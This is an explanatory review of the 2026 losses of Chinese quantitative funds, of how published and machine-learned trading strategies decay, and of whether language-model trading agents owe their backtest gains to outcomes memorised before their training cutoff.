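Chinese managers and analysts offer several explanations for July. Caixin suggests that models adapted too slowly when investors began to favour different stocks. For example, a stock that doubles over eleven months and then falls 20% in the twelfth is still up 60% over the year, so a momentum model that ranks stocks by their yearly return keeps holding it. The marketing head of a large quantitative firm makes the same point in Wang Hui's *市场风格切换倒逼量化多头策略生变* (2026).

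Slow signals help explain why models held on to falling stocks, but they explain less well why funds with access to the same prices had such different results. Wang and Hao report that the July returns of the best and worst quantitative stock-picking products at one distributor differed by nearly 50 percentage points. Among funds tied to the CSI 500, the worst lost more than 30%, while the best beat the index by over six points. Reacting faster also has a drawback, since a model that sold everything at the end of July would have missed the gains of early August.

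The managers Wang and Hao interviewed mostly attribute the differences to concentrated style bets. Many index-enhanced funds limit how far their holdings can differ from the index in industry, company size or momentum. Managers who loosened these limits earned high excess returns in the first half of 2026, when technology stocks led the market, and lost them in July. One firm in Shenzhen kept its limits tight, although clients asked almost every week whether it would buy more technology stocks. It trailed its competitors in the first half and beat its index in July. Other firms had avoided technology stocks but gave in to client pressure and bought them shortly before they fell.

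This explanation has the best evidence because it accounts for the early gains, the later losses, and the differences between funds. The evidence is still thin, since it comes mainly from anonymous managers and distributors, and no one has published the funds' exposures. If this explanation is right, people caused much of the damage that looks like model failure, because they set the limits and chose to relax them.

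A manager who spoke to Li objects that exposure is only half the story, because momentum's volatility rose severalfold in July. The objection is easiest to see in an approximate formula for excess return:

excess return ≈ *e*₁*f*₁ + *e*₂*f*₂ + … + *s*

Here *e* is the fund's exposure to a factor minus its index's exposure, *f* is the factor's return, and *s* is the return from individual stocks. Suppose *e* is 0.5 for momentum, and the factor typically moves 3% in a month. Momentum then typically adds or subtracts 1.5%. If the factor's typical move rises to 12%, the same exposure adds or subtracts 6%.

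This is consistent with the style-bet explanation, because exposure and volatility multiply. A fund with no extra exposure would have lost nothing from the rise in volatility. Volatility affects only the size of the result, so it cannot explain why the bets lost money. It can explain how a limit that seemed cautious in calm months could allow a very large loss. Higher volatility could also have forced sales. An analyst quoted by Lee thought that momentum's volatility was driving out hedge funds with limits on their estimated risk, which would have to sell regardless of what their models forecast.

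Crowding best explains why so many bets failed together. Wang and Wang report that the assets of long-only quantitative funds in China grew from about 720 billion yuan at the end of 2024 to 1.83 trillion in June 2026. The number of quantitative firms managing more than 10 billion yuan rose from four at the start of 2020 to more than 70 by mid-2026. Managers acknowledge in the China Securities Journal's *超额收益大缩水* (2026) that many of these firms used similar data and factors. Some add that trading became thinner, so the same trades moved prices further.

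Profits were already shrinking before prices fell, as they had before August 2007. The average excess return of 1,236 long-only products was 3.11% in the first half of 2026, down from 14.17% a year earlier. This gradual decline is a separate problem from the sudden loss in July, and crowding alone can produce it without any change of regime. Several years of positive excess returns make it unlikely that these strategies were merely overfitted, although published averages tend to leave out funds that have closed.

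Hu Ping, a research director at the quantitative firm Xuanyuan, tells such problems apart by how quickly excess return falls. He thinks a sudden drop points to a style bet, while a long, slow decline suggests that many of a model's signals have stopped working. The rule fits what happened in July, but it would have misled investors in the United States a year earlier, when the losses were slow and steady and then partly reversed.

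The second fall, in October, makes it harder to accept that July was a rare accident, as some managers preferred to think. Shao Xi, who founded a firm that invests in other funds, described July as a low-probability event in which strategies that had rarely moved together suddenly did. If such a month had a 1% chance of occurring, regardless of what happened in earlier months, the chance of another within three months would be only about 3%. Either the true probability was higher or the first fall made a second more likely. Both are plausible, because many funds kept similar positions after July.

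Managers' accounts of these months deserve some caution. The main indices fell heavily in October, but one firm, Dayan Capital, told the China Securities Journal that indices had risen throughout the month while most stocks fell. Such a split would have helped excuse a stock-picking model's poor results.

### Whether the funds caused the fall

Figures from an industry association suggest that quantitative funds did not cause China's July sell-off, although some Chinese investors blamed them for it, according to *Quant funds blamed for China's market decline. Data suggests they softened fall* (Wu, 2026). Several large quantitative funds bought more shares than they sold during some of the month's weakest sessions.

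That finding is narrower than the headline because it covers several funds on some days. It also comes from a body that represents the industry. Wang Zheng, an investment manager quoted in the article, says the funds keep their market exposure fixed, so they buy when prices fall.

When shares fall, a fund that keeps a fixed ratio of shares to net assets steadies the market if it holds cash, but adds to the selling if it has borrowed to buy shares. For example, a fund with 80 yuan in shares and 20 in cash would have 72 yuan in shares out of a total of 92 after a 10% fall, and would have to buy 1.6 yuan of shares to get back to 80%. A fund that has borrowed must instead sell shares to return to its original leverage, as funds did in August 2007.

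Net purchases also do not show which shares the funds traded. A fund that sold 100 yuan of AI stocks and bought 110 yuan of bank shares would count as a net buyer, but its sales would still have pushed down stocks that its competitors owned. The figures are good evidence against the claim that all quantitative funds dumped shares indiscriminately, but weak evidence against crowding. Wang Zheng himself accepts that similar models can sometimes amplify price moves.

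### The precedent of early 2024

Investors in China had reason to expect a quick recovery. In early 2024, trading in the country's smallest companies dried up, and the excess returns of quantitative funds collapsed. Some index-enhanced funds had large drawdowns, but most of them quickly regained their excess returns after the Spring Festival holiday in February. Wang and Wang list similar recoveries after setbacks in 2021 and 2025, and count these recoveries among the reasons investors had come to trust the funds.

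Three recoveries are a small sample, but some professionals acted on the same expectation. A manager in Beijing who invests in other funds told Wang and Hao that his firm had raised its share holdings from 30–35% of the portfolio to 40–45% by the end of July. It mainly bought funds tied to the CSI 500 and CSI 1000. That decision made money in August but lost money in October. By 14 October, High-Flyer's CSI 300 product was back at almost exactly its end-of-July level.

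Another manager told the China Securities Journal that after the losses of February 2024, his team stopped trading the smallest 10% of companies, even though it expected to give up some excess return. The rule would have protected his funds from a repeat of 2024, but in July 2026 the danger was in popular technology stocks. An index of China's smallest companies, which had already fallen sharply since May, lost only 1.3% from the start of July to July 30, while the CSI 300 lost 8.6%.

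## Trading rules before and after their discovery

A fund's failure is a single event, and nobody can rerun the year to see whether its model would have failed anyway. Trading rules provide larger samples because academics have published hundreds of them. The data behind each rule end on a known date, so anyone can compare the rule's profit before and after that date. On average, profit falls by about half. Some of the original profit was luck in the data, and competitors took some of the rest.

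### Ninety-seven published predictors

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016) examines 97 characteristics that 80 academic studies had found to predict stock returns. For each characteristic, McLean and Pontiff simulated a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and shorted the fifth with the lowest. They followed each portfolio through the years covered by the original study, the gap before publication (56 months on average) and the years after publication.

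| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.582% | – |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

*The declines come from a regression that compares each predictor with itself, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the averages.*

An overfitted pattern should vanish when the original data end, whether or not anyone publishes it. Competition reduces a pattern's returns only once traders know about it, and many learn of it from the publication. The first 26 points of the decline therefore estimate the statistical bias, and the other 32 estimate the effect of traders who read the research. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the bias because some traders find a pattern before publication, and their trading adds to the early decline.

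Other results support the competition explanation. After publication, trading increased in the stocks concerned, and short sellers concentrated more on those the rule would short. Returns stayed higher for predictors that relied on stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, where competition is weakest. Each published predictor also began to move more closely with other published predictors, as expected from crowding. A general improvement in market efficiency does not explain the decline, which was still 53% after McLean and Pontiff removed the average return of all predictors in each month.

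### Overfitting or competition

*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, by Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), puts more weight on overfitting. They found that the Sharpe ratios of 72 published factors fell by 43% after publication, and then tried to predict which factors would decay most. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the differences, and decay increased by five percentage points for each later year. Signs of overfitting explained another 15%. These included the number of operations needed to calculate the signal and how much the result depended on a few extreme observations. Measures of how easily competitors could trade a factor added almost no explanatory power.

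But a regression of this kind explains only why some factors decayed more than others. If competition had weakened all of them equally, its effect would not appear in the results. The year of publication fits both explanations, because later researchers could search more candidate rules and later traders could react faster.

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) compared published predictors with ones generated by computer, without a researcher's judgement. They generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts and kept those whose average return was more than two standard errors from zero in the years a published study had used. The mined ratios kept 51% of their returns in later years and the published predictors kept 53%, so academic judgement had added very little.

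Despite that similarity, another of their results suggests that published predictors are not mostly luck. The kinds of ratio that had worked best in 1963–1980 did no worse on average in 1981–2004, but after 2004 their returns fell to about 40% of the original level. An accident of the 1960s and 1970s would not have lasted through 24 years of new data, so the market must have changed. Earlier researchers attribute the change to the internet and to traders learning from academic work.

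In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) examined about 200 published strategies with and without the smallest companies, whose shares are hard to trade in large amounts. They found that little profit is left for a large investor.

| Median monthly return | All stocks | Without the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

*Before trading costs.*

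Even small trading costs would eliminate a return of 0.07% a month. Some strategies did much better than the median, but luck explains most of the differences. A strategy's *t*-statistic is its average return divided by the standard error. Across 200 worthless strategies, the *t*-statistics would have a variance of about 1, and the actual variance was 1.09. Chen and Welch therefore attribute only 1 − 1/1.09, or about 8%, of the variation to real differences, and shrink every return accordingly. The best strategy's return falls from 0.66% a month to 0.06%. Their formula shrinks each estimate towards zero. Shrinking them towards the group's average instead would leave most strategies close to the median, which is still too little to cover trading costs.

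### The best of 1,000 worthless strategies

A fund's analysts may test thousands of rules and keep one. Suppose they test 1,000 strategies on five years of data, and the true Sharpe ratio of every strategy is zero. The measured ratios will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45, and the analysts will pick the highest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected best ratio among *N* independent strategies tested on *y* years of data:

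expected best ≈ (1/√*y*) × [(1 − γ) *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))]

Here γ is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and *Z*⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With *N* = 1,000, the two *Z*⁻¹ terms are 3.09 and 3.38, and the bracket comes to 3.26. Dividing by √5 gives a Sharpe ratio of about 1.46.

| Worthless strategies tested | Best Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data | Best Sharpe ratio, 20 years of data |
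|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 0.86 |

*Calculated from the formula above.*

Trying 45 strategies with no predictive value is enough to produce a Sharpe ratio of 1 by chance. Holding back some data for a final test helps only if the analyst uses that data once. An analyst who discards a strategy that fails the final test and then tries another is selecting on the held-back data too. The formula behind the figure of 45 assumes that the strategies are independent, and 1,000 variants of one rule amount to far fewer independent attempts.

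*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a correction that compares a strategy's measured Sharpe ratio with the best ratio luck would be expected to produce from the same number of attempts. It also allows for returns that do not follow a bell curve. If a five-year backtest shows a ratio of 2, that looks conclusive on its own, at about 4.5 standard errors above zero. But if it was the best of 1,000 attempts, luck alone would be expected to produce a best ratio of 1.46. The measured ratio is only 1.2 standard errors above that, which gives a confidence level of about 89%. The correction requires the number of attempts, which analysts rarely report.

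### Backtests compared with later results

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 trading algorithms that members of the public had written and backtested on the website Quantopian. Each algorithm had at least six months of later data. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the Sharpe ratio on that later data, a correlation below 0.16.

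Overfitting is only part of the reason. Six months is also too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well, with a standard error of about 1.4. If the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and every backtest covered five years, the backtests would explain only about 6% of the variation in six months of later results, even with no overfitting and no change in the market. A better sign of overfitting is that the gap between backtested and later performance grew with the number of backtests the author had run, which noise in the later results would not cause.

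Professionals' backtests also proved too optimistic. Alpha Architect (2018), an investment firm that summarises academic research, describes a comparison of about 215 strategy indices from 17 investment banks. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6 years. Sharpe ratios fell by at least half in every asset class, and only 18 of the indices matched or beat their backtests. About half the indices should have done so if the backtests had been unbiased and the market had stayed the same. The comparison doesn't show how much of the fall came from overfitting and how much from competition after launch.

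### Machine-learned stock selection

Chen and Welch acknowledge that machine-learned combinations of published signals seem to earn more than the signals separately. In *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023) examined where such profits come from. One of their tests used a neural network with three hidden layers to predict each US stock's return for the next month. From 1987 to 2017, the test portfolio bought the tenth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and shorted the tenth with the lowest.

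| Stocks traded | Monthly return | Return beyond six standard factors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.47% | 2.24% |
| Without the smallest companies | 1.24% | 0.35% |
| Companies with a credit rating | 1.37% | 0.65% |
| Rated companies not close to a downgrade | 0.67% | −0.03% |

*Equally weighted portfolios, from the internet appendix to the paper.*

The second column subtracts what an investor could have earned from six well-known factors without a neural network. Excluding the smallest companies removes most of the network's advantage over those factors. In portfolios that give larger companies more weight, finews.asia reports that the risk-adjusted return also fell, by 62% without the smallest companies and by 80% without distressed ones.

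The last row of the table leaves out companies from 12 months before a downgrade to 12 months after it, though no investor could have known a year in advance which companies to leave out. Removing them raised the return of the bottom tenth of rated companies from 0.06% to 1.10% a month, which shows that the network had earned much of its profit by shorting companies in trouble. Shares in such companies are often difficult or expensive to borrow.

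The network in the table was trained on all stocks. When Avramov and colleagues trained it without the smallest companies, its return on the remaining stocks rose from 1.24% to 1.51% a month, and its return beyond the six factors rose from 0.35% to 0.66%. The patterns it had learned from the smallest companies evidently fitted larger ones less well. Part of the lost profit therefore came from a mismatch between the training data and the stocks traded, which a different sample of existing data could fix.

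These returns are before trading costs, which are high because the portfolio changes a lot each month. Dickerson, Nozawa and Robotti (2024), in *The Low Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied corporate bonds, which trade much less often than stocks. They found that even the latest machine-learned strategies earned nothing or lost money after costs and after adjusting for the bond market's return. But Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, got better returns after costs by including those costs in the objective the model learns from. *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* also finds that learned signals remained profitable in recent years and among the stocks that the portfolio bought.

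A less visible bias comes from the choice of inputs. A model tested on the 1990s may use predictors that researchers discovered only in the 2000s and published because the predictors had worked. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) gave their models a broad set of accounting signals that an investor could have constructed at the time. The strategies still made money, but significantly less than earlier studies had reported.

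### Decay in learned signals

*When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) adapts an image-recognition model to stock price charts and freezes it before 2001. The model's portfolios had a Sharpe ratio of 8.49 over the first nine years, 7.91 over the next eight, and 4.41 for 2018–2025. They give tiny companies as much weight as large ones, so the decline is more informative than the ratios themselves. The model worked for 17 years before it weakened noticeably, whereas one that had fitted only chance patterns of the 1990s would have failed at once.

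A second version, trained on data from 1993–2007, with settings chosen using data from 2008–2009, had a Sharpe ratio of 6.79 in 2010–2025, compared with 5.51 for the frozen model. Training on newer data recovered some of the lost performance, which suggests that the patterns had changed as well as weakened.

Frequent retraining may not be enough, however. Zhang (2025), in *Trading with the Devil*, studied strategies built on large pretrained time-series models. These models are expensive to train, so many traders may share the same one. The model's estimated Sharpe ratio declined steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, even though it was adjusted every week. Two years is a short period for measuring a Sharpe ratio, but the decline is consistent with competition, since retraining on prices cannot restore a profit that other traders have already taken.

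*AlphaAgent* (2025) measures how well several common signals predicted returns on China's CSI 500 stocks over five years. The correlation between signal and return started between 0.022 and 0.036 and fell to almost zero. *AlphaAgent* attributes much of this decline to crowding but does not test that explanation. It also promotes a rival method, which uses a language model to invent signals and whose correlation stayed at about 0.02. A separate problem with this method is that the language model's training data may include how the test years turned out.

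Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), live performance is still an open question even for the best-supported methods.

### Telling overfitting from a changed market

For published predictors, statistical bias accounts for at most 26 points of the 58-point decline, or about 45%. The share could be much higher for a strategy that someone picked from thousands of private backtests, and outsiders cannot estimate it without knowing the number of backtests. A fund that blames a new regime for poor results in its first months of trading therefore has a weak case unless it can show how many backtests it ran.

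The timing of the loss is the most useful evidence of its cause. If a strategy worked for years after its design was fixed and then stopped, competition or a change in the market is a more likely cause than overfitting. Chorok Lee's *Predicting Factor Decay* (2026) gives a borderline example. A model fitted to data from 1990–1995 used returns on cheap stocks to predict returns on small ones. The relation held in 1996–2007 but disappeared in 2013–2024. Real decay is plausible because the relation passed one test on new data. But Lee examined 30 relations, so this one may have passed that test by luck.

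McLean and Pontiff report that the strongest signals decay rapidly, and Lee reports the same. The strongest signals in any sample tend to be the ones that benefited most from luck, so they would fall furthest even if nobody copied them. Traders do have the most reason to copy strong signals, but the rapid decay alone does not show that they did.

Patterns found in US data can also be tested in other countries, where they may hold if they are real. Falck and colleagues found that Sharpe ratios were 25% to 50% lower in other countries after adjusting for the smaller number of stocks. The decline after publication is similar, so overfitting could explain much of both. However, accounting rules differ between countries, and the foreign data start in 1996 at the earliest, when traders already knew many of the factors.

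Even a good live record is weaker evidence of skill than it looks if investors notice only the funds that survive. Among 1,000 funds with no skill and an even chance of making money each year, about 31 will be profitable five years in a row. When those funds later do worse, their managers can point to a real record and blame a change in the market, although the record was due to luck.

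## Language models as traders before and after their training cutoff

When a published trading rule weakens, researchers have to estimate how much of its earlier profit was luck and how much competitors have since taken. A language model, a program trained on a vast collection of text to predict text, allows a cleaner comparison because its developer usually states a training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The model may have memorised how markets moved before that date from articles and price tables, but it can't have memorised how they moved afterwards.

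A trading agent collects prices and news, asks a language model what to buy and sell, and sends the orders to a broker or a simulator. Many published agents have beaten the market in backtests. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, November 2026) tested agents built on five recent models. The agents made no reliable profit on events after the models' training cutoff, and their clearest gains before the cutoff came from what the models had memorized in training.

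### How a backtest leaks

Leakage occurs when a model is tested on a decision with information from after that decision. This information can enter through the data. For example, if a company reports its earnings at 4:05pm, five minutes after the market closes, a database that files headlines by date pairs the report with that day's closing price. The backtest then lets the model buy at a price set before the news came out.

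In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured this effect with a rule that bought after good earnings news and shorted after bad. On 2026 data, the rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were filed by date. It lost 0.07% per trade when each headline became available only at the minute it was published and orders went through at the next market open.

Accurate timestamps do not help if the model has already learned the outcome in training. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a hopeful article about housing from 2007. A model trained only on earlier text might rate the article as optimistic, while one trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis might rate it as negative and appear to have predicted the crash, even if the article was not in its training data.

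A small amount of memory can make a backtest look excellent. If a model remembers the direction of a share *m* of price moves and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

*m* + (1 − *m*)/2

When *m* is 18%, the model's accuracy is 59%. If it makes 100 independent trades a year, each winning or losing the same amount, its Sharpe ratio is about 1.8. After the cutoff, *m* is zero, so the expected Sharpe ratio is also zero.

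### Earnings announcements in 2020, 2022 and 2026

Wang's main test covers 598 earnings announcements by 56 large US companies. About two days before the market reacted to each announcement, the agent decided whether to buy the stock, short it or stay out. It closed any position at the end of the reaction day. Wang ran every decision twice, once showing the agent the company's ticker symbol and the dates (the "named" version) and once disguising them (the "blind" version).

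The largest difference came from an agent that used Gemini 3.5 Flash and reasoned in several steps. That model's training cutoff is January 2025, which is after 2020 and 2022 but before 2026.

| Gemini 3.5 Flash agent | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the named version | +0.33% | −0.26% |
| Its advantage over the blind version | +0.30 points | −0.22 points |

*Average per announcement, relative to the S&P 500 and after costs. The second row also adjusts for exposure to the market and common factors.*

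The first row is weak evidence by itself because the market also changed. Buying before every announcement earned 0.71% each time in 2020 and lost 0.33% in 2026. But the named and blind versions traded the same announcements, so memory more easily explains why names stopped helping than a worse year for buyers does. Not every model showed this effect. For the three others that covered the full sample, the two versions never differed by more than 0.07 points.

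Wang also gave GPT-5.6 Luna only the ticker and the dates. It named the right direction for 59.2% of the announcements before its cutoff, which implies, by the formula above, that it remembered about 18% of them. Its accuracy on the 137 later announcements was 53.3%. The drop could be chance, since the standard error for 137 guesses is about four percentage points. The change in how often the model traded is stronger evidence, as it proposed 173 trades before the cutoff and none after it.

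In this test, which included no news or prices, the model was right 57.9% of the time over the whole sample. No agent that read the headlines and other data was right more than 54.5% of the time. A model can therefore have knowledge that one prompt brings out and another does not.

Wang's strictest test uses the 75 announcements from July 2026 onwards, all after every model's training cutoff. One of 34 agent versions had a return more than two standard errors above zero, about what luck would produce. A sample this small cannot rule out modest skill, because an agent would need to be right more than 62.7% of the time for its result to be significant.

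### Trading for a whole year

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* tests agents that manage a portfolio through the crash and rebound of 2020, the long decline of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Across 91 runs of six models, none had a significant alpha, the return left after subtracting what the market and common factors would have earned. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The alpha of a single run is much less certain than this average, with a standard error of about seven percentage points.

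GPT-5.6 Luna had also memorized some past stock moves, but this did little for its results. When Wang asked it how individual stocks had moved in 2022, its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking, compared with 0.25 for moves after the cutoff. Its forecasts were no better when its prompts included the companies' names. Across 43 pairs of runs, agents given the names earned 1.3 points more than agents without them, mainly because they held more of the market.

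The blind agents traded badly in 2020. They held 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak, 14% at the March low and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. The simple volatility rule in the account of Renaissance's losses makes the same mistake. All six models had training cutoffs after 2022, so their training data could have included accounts of the rebound, but the agents still sold near the bottom when the dates were disguised.

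### Earlier results with GPT-4o

Most of the 2025 research used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that it could often state past levels of the S&P 500 exactly, and past unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. They told it to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after it, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after its real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though that figure can rest on only a few quarters.

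*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, on Nasdaq-100 stocks in two half-years, one in 2021, before the model's training cutoff, and one in late 2024, after it. The market rose by between 13% and 14% in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

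A fall of half to three quarters still leaves a positive return, though *Profit Mirage* describes it as a collapse to "a statistical zero". The five consistent results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because half a year is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well and all five agents used the same model in the same two markets. The two periods were matched on the market's overall return, but they may have differed in other ways, such as which stocks led.

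Two further experiments test for memory more directly. Li, Zeng and colleagues altered the news, prices and indicators shown to agents for ten stocks in 2022 and 2023, and between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. This is consistent with the agents reciting outcomes they already knew, but agents that ignored their inputs for any other reason would behave the same way, and the experiment did not include events after the cutoff for comparison.

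The second experiment is more convincing because the researchers caused the memorization themselves, by giving two small models extra training on financial data for 2020–2022. On months from that period, one model's accuracy rose from 52% to 72% and the other's from 55% to 77%. On data that neither had seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth, so the extra training improved the backtest but made the models worse at forecasting.

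### Longer tests and more stocks

Besides memory, the selection bias that affects other backtests could easily have inflated the published results, because many agents had traded fewer than ten famous stocks for less than a year. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem using FINSABER, a testing system that covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the stock market.

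An agent called FinMem had reportedly gained 62% trading Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023. In the first rerun, under the original conditions, it gained 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with the larger GPT-4o. Both results beat holding Tesla, which lost 20%, but on Netflix FinMem did worse than holding the stock.

They then ran FinMem and a second agent, FinAgent, over the two decades on stocks chosen by fixed rules. With randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. The agents also lagged in strongly rising and strongly falling years.

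| Year for the S&P 500 | Buy and hold | FinAgent | FinMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose 20% or more | 0.61 | 0.12 | −0.19 |
| Fell 20% or more | −0.28 | −0.38 | −0.97 |

*Average Sharpe ratios.*

Li, Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious when prices rise and too aggressive when they fall. They have little evidence for the second claim, because 2008 appears to be the only year in the sample when the index fell by 20% or more. In 2022 it fell by slightly less than 20%.

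Nearly all of these years came before GPT-4o's cutoff. Li, Kim and colleagues acknowledge the possible leakage but argue that it could only have helped the agents, which makes their failure stronger evidence. This is plausible but not certain. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model prompted to forecast from a past date may imitate a forecaster who does not know the outcome. They also cite research in which a model forecast better from anonymised headlines than from the originals, perhaps because general knowledge about a famous company interfered with its forecasts. A poor result in years before the cutoff is therefore also hard to interpret.

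### Better reasoning and fresher news

Neither access to current news nor a more capable model, which might reason better about that news, has so far closed the gap between trading results before and after the training cutoff. For dates before the cutoff, a model can draw on training data about what happened next. News after the cutoff covers only what has already happened, so it can't replace that knowledge.

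Wang removed the headlines from 18 blind runs that used GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.5 Flash. Returns changed by −0.3 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to +2.7. Giving each stock another company's headlines made no clear difference either. These runs include years before the training cutoff, so they measure the value of news overall, not just after the cutoff.

News helped so little partly because prices reacted to it quickly. Among ten heavily covered stocks in 2026, prices moved 0.92% in the direction of earnings news by the end of the next day, with 0.40 percentage points of that move coming within about an hour. The move left for a slower trader varied too much to distinguish from zero.

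Adding reasoning steps did not improve trades before earnings announcements. Wang compared a single request to the model with an agent that summarised market expectations and considered the results of similar companies before deciding. The difference in adjusted return ranged from −0.12 to +0.04 points per announcement. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, two multi-step versions did better with company names before the training cutoff but not after it, while the single-request version did better with names in both periods. Extra steps may give a model more chances to use memorised information, but results from one model are weak evidence for this.

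Wang used small and mid-sized models. Stronger ones might do better, but the available comparison gives little evidence of this. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, replayed 416 real trading situations with several of the most advanced models and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions.

### Live trials

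Live trading removes leakage because future prices can't be in a model's training data. The best-known trial is Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 argues that fixed tests soon end up in models' training data, so a changing market is a better test. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场* (2026) reports that the competition has had two seasons, with real money and no human intervention.

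In the first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, six models each started with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

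Together, the language models in the crypto trading contest lost 30% of the money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that the worst loss was 63% and that the season lasted just over two weeks.

Over about two weeks, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is nearly 5. A model would need a measured ratio of almost 10 before anyone could confidently call it better than luck, so the Alpha Arena ranking is almost no evidence of forecasting skill. In Wang's year-long simulations, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The Alpha Arena losses do show that several agents took very large risks, since a cautious portfolio would be very unlikely to lose more than half its value in two weeks.

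The academic trial LiveTradeBench lasted 50 days, which still leaves a standard error above 2. Wang also points out that each trading day happens only once. A model released next year cannot trade on the same days as earlier models.

Barton and colleagues had far more accounts through their company, DXRG, which runs trading agents for customers. In February and March 2026, 3,505 customer-funded accounts traded small, speculative cryptocurrencies for 21 days. A second group of agents made 14,596 trades between June and August. But the 3,505 accounts all traded in the same market during the same three weeks, so they do not amount to 3,505 independent tests.

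The data are better suited to studying behaviour. About 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point in their first day, but nearly half of those ended in a loss. Barton and colleagues estimate that a mechanical rule for closing positions would have recovered 0.39% per position. Part of the weakness was therefore in deciding when to sell, a different problem from predicting prices in unfamiliar conditions.

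### Pretrained time-series models

Some researchers use large models pretrained on sequences of numbers, such as prices or electricity demand, instead of text. The strategies Zhang studied, described earlier, relied on such a model. Zhang adjusted the model every week, so the strategies' decline cannot be measured by comparing results before and after a single cutoff.

Pretraining on real prices can also leak test data into the model. If the training collection includes the years used for the backtest, the model may already have fitted the price movements it must predict. Raman and colleagues describe pretraining on artificial series instead. These need not contain any real market outcome, but they reflect their designer's assumptions about how markets behave. Raman and colleagues warn that later training on real data may not correct those assumptions. Their paper sets out a research programme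 and does not test either approach on market data.

### Recall or a skill that stopped working

A language model that trades on outcomes memorized in training does well up to its training cutoff and badly afterwards. Its returns look much like those of a fund whose strategy stopped working when the market changed. But the fund may have found a relation that was real until then, whereas the language model may never have had a way to forecast.

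Blind tests, which disguise the companies, are one way to tell whether a model has lost a real skill or only its memory of the outcomes. If a model forecasts well without company names before the cutoff and badly after it, a real skill may have failed. None of the blind versions of Wang's agents predicted the direction of earnings reactions significantly better than a coin toss over the full sample, so the tests did not show a skill that could have failed later. However, disguising the companies may have hidden useful information as well as blocking recall.

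The anonymisation may also have left too many clues. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a company's call with investors, with all names, numbers, places and dates removed. The model correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. It also recognised the company in every anonymised call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A model that does well in a blind test on data from before its cutoff could therefore still be remembering what happened.

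Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a model's outputs about periods it remembers cannot show whether a correct forecast came from skill or memory, because either would produce the same forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) takes a more practical approach, with a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation. The test can expose a suspicious backtest, but it cannot show how the model would have performed without the memory.

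Researchers can avoid the problem by training models only on text written before a chosen date, or by testing ordinary models only after their cutoffs. In one set of results from *MemTrial* (2026), a study of agents that manage portfolios, five of six models fell behind an equal split of the money after their cutoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception to the usual decline, staying ahead by 0.08 percentage points a month over the eight months available. An advantage that small could easily be luck.

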